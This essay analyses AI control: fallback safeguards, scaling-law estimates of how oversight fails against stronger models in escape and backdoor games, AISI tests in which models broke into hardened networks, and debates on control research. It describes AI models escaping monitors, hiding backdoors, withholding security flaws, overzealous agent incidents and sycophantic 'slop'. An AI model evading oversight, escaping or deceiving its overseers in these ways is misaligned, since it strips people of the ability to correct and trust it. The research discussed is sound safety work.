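Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. The simple controller can only brake, slowing the car by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The decision unit checks ten times a second, and between checks the complex controller might accelerate by up to 3 metres per second each second. The car would then cover about 2 metres, reach 20.3 metres per second and need another 41.2 metres to stop. The decision unit must therefore hand control to the simple controller unless the lorry is more than about 43.2 metres away.

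This calculation holds whatever the complex controller is, even if it is a neural network trying to hit the lorry. The engineers have to know how well the brakes work and trust the sensors, and the complex controller must have no way to interfere with the brakes, the sensors or the decision unit. They also need a safe state that the car can still reach. Here, stopping short of the lorry is safe enough. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its simple controller has to be able to fly it.

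For the software company, the obvious safe state is the last version that worked. If a change makes the live systems crash, the release system can automatically restore the old version, no matter who wrote the change or how ingenious it was. If a change destroys customers' records, the company can restore them from a backup, provided the agent couldn't alter the backup as well. But once outsiders have copied the records, there is no safe state to return to, so the company has to block the change before release or keep the data from leaving. Simplex therefore helps with only some of the outcomes the company wants to prevent.

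### Oversight when nobody can specify the answer

Much valuable work has neither a precise specification nor a safe state to fall back on, so somebody has to exercise judgement. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how such judgement becomes less successful as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat it, the Houdini. They used the results of many pairings to give each model separate Guard and Houdini ratings under the Elo system from chess.

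The system turns the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then:

Pr(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the exponent is zero and the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. A 200-point gap gives 24%, and an 800-point gap gives 1%. Each further 400 points divides the Guard's odds by ten.

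These ratings measure skill at one game, while "more capable" usually means more capable in general. Engels and colleagues therefore compared each model's skill at a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. They model the relationship as a line with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game properly. Above that level, its skill rises with general ability until it reaches a point where more ability makes no difference.

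In a simple counting game, two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 can always bring the count to 6, 11, 16 and then 21, whatever the other player does. Someone who knows this and goes first will beat a superintelligence every time. Freivalds' test, a randomized check of matrix multiplication, gives the weaker side a similar advantage because being more capable doesn't help the opponent.

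The four oversight games have no such perfect strategy. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two opposing debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program for it. Wargames is a role-play in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company while a third model narrates.

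Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well a trusted overseer could deal with a model 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The 9.4% for Wargames happens to be close to the 9% from the formula, although the 400 points are a gap in general ability for the Wargames figure and a gap in skill at the game for the formula. The estimates for all four games fall further as the gap widens, with Debate levelling off at about 50%.

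All of these estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result.

Splitting a capability gap into smaller steps helps only if the overseer has an advantage in the game. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that neither side has an advantage when they are equally capable. One step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9.1% of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only 5.8% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal capability, one step succeeds 50% of the time. Each of two smaller steps succeeds 76% of the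 time, or 58% overall. With four steps, overall success falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail.

Control can't rely on these intermediate steps, because under its cautious assumptions a model doesn't become trusted just because one overseer failed to catch it. A company that uses a single weak monitor to watch a much stronger agent takes only one step, and the estimates for one step can't be better than those for the best number of steps.

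There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a real company. Engels and colleagues told the models to play the opponent, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. The malicious functions in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans. Stronger models did better at that game mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker models, so the low figure for that game reflects coding skill more than deception. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and votes on a website are an imperfect measure of general ability.

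A company can also give its overseer advantages that the experiment didn't allow. The overseer may have days to examine a change and can try it on a test machine, and the agent may lose its access after a single failure. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing arrangements that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. In Debate, for example, extra ability improved judges' results but helped debaters little.

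Even a good arrangement gets worse with repetition if one failure is permanent. Engels and colleagues give a half-life for keeping control, similar to that of a radioactive material. If oversight fails for good with probability p on each occasion, the number of occasions until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is:

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

That is about 69 occasions with p at 1%, and fewer than seven with p at 10%. This assumes that the risk is the same each time and doesn't depend on earlier outcomes, but it illustrates why a success rate that seems respectable for one test may be far too low for an agent in daily use.

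### How quickly barriers age

A company could accept that its reviewers will fall behind and rely more on technical barriers, some of which work no matter how persuasive the model is. But the software that enforces these barriers was mostly built to withstand human attackers, and models have become much better at attacking software during 2026.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. The model finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for triggering alarms, so the institute could not say whether it could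 attack a well-defended system.

The institute then built a series of harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The designers of earlier simulations had planted a weak path for models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network's aim as testing whether a model can find and use a way in by itself.

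According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both of these OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
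|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest that the model's true success rate is at least about 78%, because a lower rate would produce a perfect record less than one time in twenty. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

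Several of the test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so the results don't apply to the publicly available versions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists others. The machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The network was small and entirely on-premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

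Some of these conditions matter less for AI control than for an attack by outsiders. A company's own agent usually starts with legitimate access, so a head start is normal. The lack of anyone responding to alarms matters more, because monitoring and quick shutdown are much of what control adds to ordinary security. A 15-hour attack leaves plenty of time for someone to notice and stop it, but in the July incident staff at the same institute took about three days to notice.

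We also can't conclude that every barrier is about to fail. Zero Energy was a network of general-purpose machines running large amounts of software, which is a far bigger target than a verified kernel or a test machine with no outside connection. A barrier probably stays secure for longer if it relies on less software. But a company can't put most of an agent's useful work behind barriers that simple, and will often rely on carefully secured ordinary systems instead.

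OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support this rating for both models. In September, however, the testing company Irregular had reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, so they don't contradict each other. But anyone who had treated the September result as a safety margin would have had to reassess it before the end of the year.

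The best models now appear to improve faster than developers can build demanding tests for them. A company that spends five months preparing a thorough evaluation may no longer use the model by the time the evaluation is done. The same problem affects comparisons between the model's capabilities and those of whoever tests the safeguards.

Defenders can use the same models. A company can have one search its barriers for flaws and then repair whatever it finds, for a few hundred dollars a time if the British figures are any guide. Even an untrusted model's findings are useful, because engineers can check that each flaw is real, but they can't check that the list is complete. A misaligned model might withhold the most useful flaw, so a company has reason to use several different models and to treat a clean report as weak evidence.

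Stronger barriers also don't help people judge what the agent does behind them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's tests, some faster than expected. The usable range ends where the first safeguard fails, so if reviewers can no longer tell what the software agent's changes would do, the company will have to limit the agent to work they can check, even if its barriers hold.

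## Whether a temporary safeguard is worth having

If control works only until a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, its value depends on what people do before then. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that they will probably waste that time and that control does little to prevent this.

### Wentworth's case

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, divides the future into two stages. Early transformative AI is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research. Superintelligence comes later and is far more capable. The case against control research then has five premises:

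1. Control research deals only with scheming, and only in early transformative AI.
2. Superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves some hard problems of alignment, and nobody yet knows how.
3. Most of the total risk therefore comes from superintelligence. A 2% to 20% chance that early AI schemes successfully is plausible, but it is a small part of the total.
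4. Early AI matters mainly because companies hope to use it to solve those alignment problems, and it may instead produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
5. Preventing scheming does not prevent slop.

Adding more stages does not change the argument, because each generation of AI then has to solve the alignment problems of the next.

Slop is a particular danger here because nobody can test a plan for aligning superintelligence without building a superintelligence and risking disaster. A weak checker can catch a wrong matrix product or an invalid proof, but no similar check exists for an alignment plan. Wentworth therefore expects the same models to make real breakthroughs where people can verify the results and to produce slop in alignment, partly because training rewards whatever appeals to the graders. The successes of 2026 fit this fairly well, since many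 of the most impressive are machine-checked proofs.

This can go wrong without any deception. A sycophantic model might supply clever arguments for its users' favourite idea. Researchers might ask it to criticise its own plan and get answers that merely sound right. They might correctly establish that the model is not scheming, and then trust the plan for that reason. In other scenarios, the company's leaders either never ask for alignment work or want it only for show. A commenter objected that no technical research can fix bad leadership, and that self-deceiving researchers would ruin every branch of safety research, not only control. Someone replied that leaders and regulators find it much easier to act sensibly in a field that engineers understand well.

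Control deals with more than scheming, because access limits and approval rules also restrain an overzealous agent. But these measures easily miss slop, since an honest model that hands over a mistaken plan takes no forbidden step, and an investigation of its motives would find nothing wrong. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski accepted that slop is a plausible route to disaster and suggested that it gives alignment and capabilities researchers a shared interest, presumably in making models' work more reliable.

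### Where Shlegeris disagrees

Buck Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations. He was not persuaded that control should get less than about 20% of AI safety research effort. He thought that stopping early models from escaping or from sabotaging research on a large scale was clearly good, whatever came afterwards. For example, an escaped model might push developers to build a superintelligence that they could not control and would not otherwise have built. He had not tried to justify a figure for this benefit.

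Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control. Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that problem is simpler, but planned to work more on the research problem. He considers getting good research out of an honest model a separate problem, though he is keen for people to work on it. He added that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the model is also scheming.

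Shlegeris and Wentworth agree about a good deal. Shlegeris claims only that control probably reduces the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, not that it fixes slop or works for every superintelligence. About eight months later, Wentworth identified scheming in early transformative AI as their remaining disagreement, which they had not debated. Wentworth expects scheming to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite.

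Events since then have not resolved it. Investigators of the summer 2026 incidents mostly found excessive zeal and no settled plan against the developers, which is roughly what Wentworth would expect. But Wentworth also suggested that simple checks, such as reading a model's written reasoning, might still work well enough against very capable models. That looks less likely now that Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI have all reported signs that such monitoring is getting harder.

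Another objection, raised in the discussion of Wentworth's post, is that companies will also use controlled models to build superintelligence faster. Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment research needs 20 years and superintelligence needs 10. If AI makes both ten times faster, superintelligence still arrives first, after one year instead of ten. Shlegeris replied that one could raise the same objection to anything that gives developers more options, but acknowledged that this did not make it wrong.

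Control might help safety research more than capabilities research. Safety progress is harder to measure than capabilities progress, so a scheming model could more easily get away with doing bad safety research, and control would correct a larger loss there. But helping safety research more would not slow the development of superintelligence.

One defender of control replied that developers could use the time to aim for something more modest than superintelligence, namely AIs that are trustworthy and capable enough to take over safety research from people. Redwood also argued, in its original case for control, that companies should hold off on building vastly superintelligent systems for as long as weaker ones can solve the critical problems. The plan therefore depends on companies restraining themselves as well as on control.

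### A model with two risks

A commenter put numbers on Wentworth's two stages. Let p be the risk of catastrophe from early AI, and q the risk from superintelligence if humanity gets that far. The chance of surviving both is:

(1 − p)(1 − q)

The commenter set the early risk, p, at 10% and the later risk, q, at 99%, so the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. In the commenter's example, spending a billion dollars on control halves the early risk to 5%, while spending the same amount on alignment reduces the later risk to 98%. These figures were chosen so that each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving one stage. Control then raises overall survival to 0.95%, and alignment raises it to 1.8%.

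Alignment gains 0.9 percentage points and control only 0.05, so the money does 18 times as much good in alignment. The commenter still concluded that both are well worth a billion dollars when so much is at stake. Wentworth concluded the opposite.

The result changes a great deal if the later risk is 20%. Doubling the odds of surviving superintelligence, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, now reduces that risk to about 11%:

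| Later risk | Survival with neither | With control research | With alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 80% |

Alignment research is still the better choice, but it now adds only twice as much as control. Control adds four percentage points, 80 times as much as before. If alignment research could remove only one percentage point of the later risk, as in the original example, survival would rise to 72.9% and control would be much better.

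The case against control depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence will almost certainly be fatal, since a measure that only helps people survive until it arrives would then have little value. Nobody can reliably measure that probability, and reasonable people can choose very different estimates.

The formula also treats the two risks as separate, but control might reduce the later risk too if it prevents early models from sabotaging alignment research. With the commenter's figures, halving the early risk and cutting the later risk to 98% gives a survival chance of 1.9%, which is higher than with alignment research alone.

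But control could also make developers overconfident and so increase the later risk. Reducing the chance of surviving the later stage by about a nineteenth would cancel the gain from halving the early risk. This would take a rise in the later risk from 20% to about 24%, or from 99% to only 99.05%, so a pessimist about superintelligence should worry more about small side effects of this kind.

### Ways that control could do harm

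In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), Jan Kulveit argued that control could have the side effect of preventing useful warnings. If alignment is going badly, society would probably defeat many of the early takeover attempts that control prevents, and the damage would alert people to the danger. With fewer such warnings, the first attempt that people take seriously may come from a model that nobody can stop. A commenter on Wentworth's post had raised much the same worry.

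One reply was that this objection applies equally to alignment research, since better-behaved models also cause fewer frightening accidents. That is fair, but it does not show that the effect is small. A better answer is that control can produce warnings of its own by catching a model misbehaving, which Redwood counts as a success. The commenter doubted this would be enough, because a company might keep using a model it had caught. People outside a company also won't learn of an incident there unless the company discloses it.

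The British incident of July 2026 suggests that an incident can serve as a warning without harming anyone, since UK AISI found no resulting harm but still tightened its security. But more capable models followed within months, so Kulveit could reasonably reply that the near miss led people to repair the safeguards but not to change course.

Another commenter called the mass surveillance and forced labour of misaligned AIs a potential moral horror. A defender of control replied that the techniques seem harmless unless it is wrong to frustrate a model's desire to take over, and also supported finding out what models want and preserving their weights so that people can compensate them later. These measures would not satisfy everyone, but the plan would at least address possible harm to the models.

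### When one failure is final

Roman Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, objects to partial safety in general. He concludes that humanity cannot remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He argues that the best we can hope for is safer AI, which is not enough when a failure could end humanity. He considers restricted environments and shut-off switches temporary measures at best.

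The paper deals mainly with the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. People may get several chances to control weaker systems but only one to control such a superintelligence. Yampolskiy therefore writes that, for existential risks, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

That is true if the risk never falls, because even a small constant risk makes eventual failure almost certain. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 98%. Imperfect safety can be enough, as long as the yearly risks add up to a small total. Yampolskiy could answer that the risk from self-improving systems is more likely to rise. It would tend to rise if a company kept the same safeguards while its models became more capable.

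If safer AI is not good enough, we need to know what would be better. Yampolskiy suggests considering limited moratoriums and even partial bans on some kinds of AI. These also offer only partial safety, because they can fail, for example if one country secretly ignores them. The comparison is therefore between imperfect measures, and a government could combine a moratorium on superintelligence with control of existing systems.

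Yampolskiy also accepts that solving easier versions of the problem can be useful and add to the available safety mechanisms. Controlling early models is one of these easier versions. The objection is therefore much stronger against relying on control for superintelligence, which Redwood also rejects, than against using control now.

### Slowing down so that safeguards can keep up

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes three abilities that safe development needs: developing new capabilities safely, judging how risky they are, and holding back when necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. Control mostly contributes to developing new capabilities safely. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made proposals that would help with holding back.

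In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. The essay outlines a law that would require independent testing and place evaluators inside AI companies. Companies would have to assess the risks both before training a new model and before using it internally, and disclose serious incidents, which would partly address the worry about warnings that nobody hears.

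Amodei also proposes a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. After a company develops a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could use that time to test its safeguards against the new model. Even 90 days may be too short, because a demanding test can take longer to build.

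Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the main first stage of training, for its next generation of models. The delay runs from November to January, and Anthropic will extend it if progress on security and alignment is unsatisfactory (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who moved earlier. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

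The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that pausing the training run will do very little to slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, because research continues while the run is paused. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give less than a week.

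Six weeks is an estimate of how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive, and it doesn't account for what Anthropic will do with that time. The delay may well be worthwhile if the company uses it to make the next model's weights much harder to steal, but it gives other safeguards almost no extra time to catch up.

Waiting periods do better in the same model because they apply after every advance. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, repeated throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than what Amodei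 proposed.

A deeper disagreement is about how much time is needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful companies can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. That is longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

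The timing of a slowdown also matters. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises rules that let development continue until auditors reject a company's argument that its model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than expected. Control has a similar weakness, because a company discovers the limits of its safeguards mainly by testing them.

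Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing companies down earlier by limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of their computing power. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway progress in AI by about a year. They expect even that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put more lasting limits in place.
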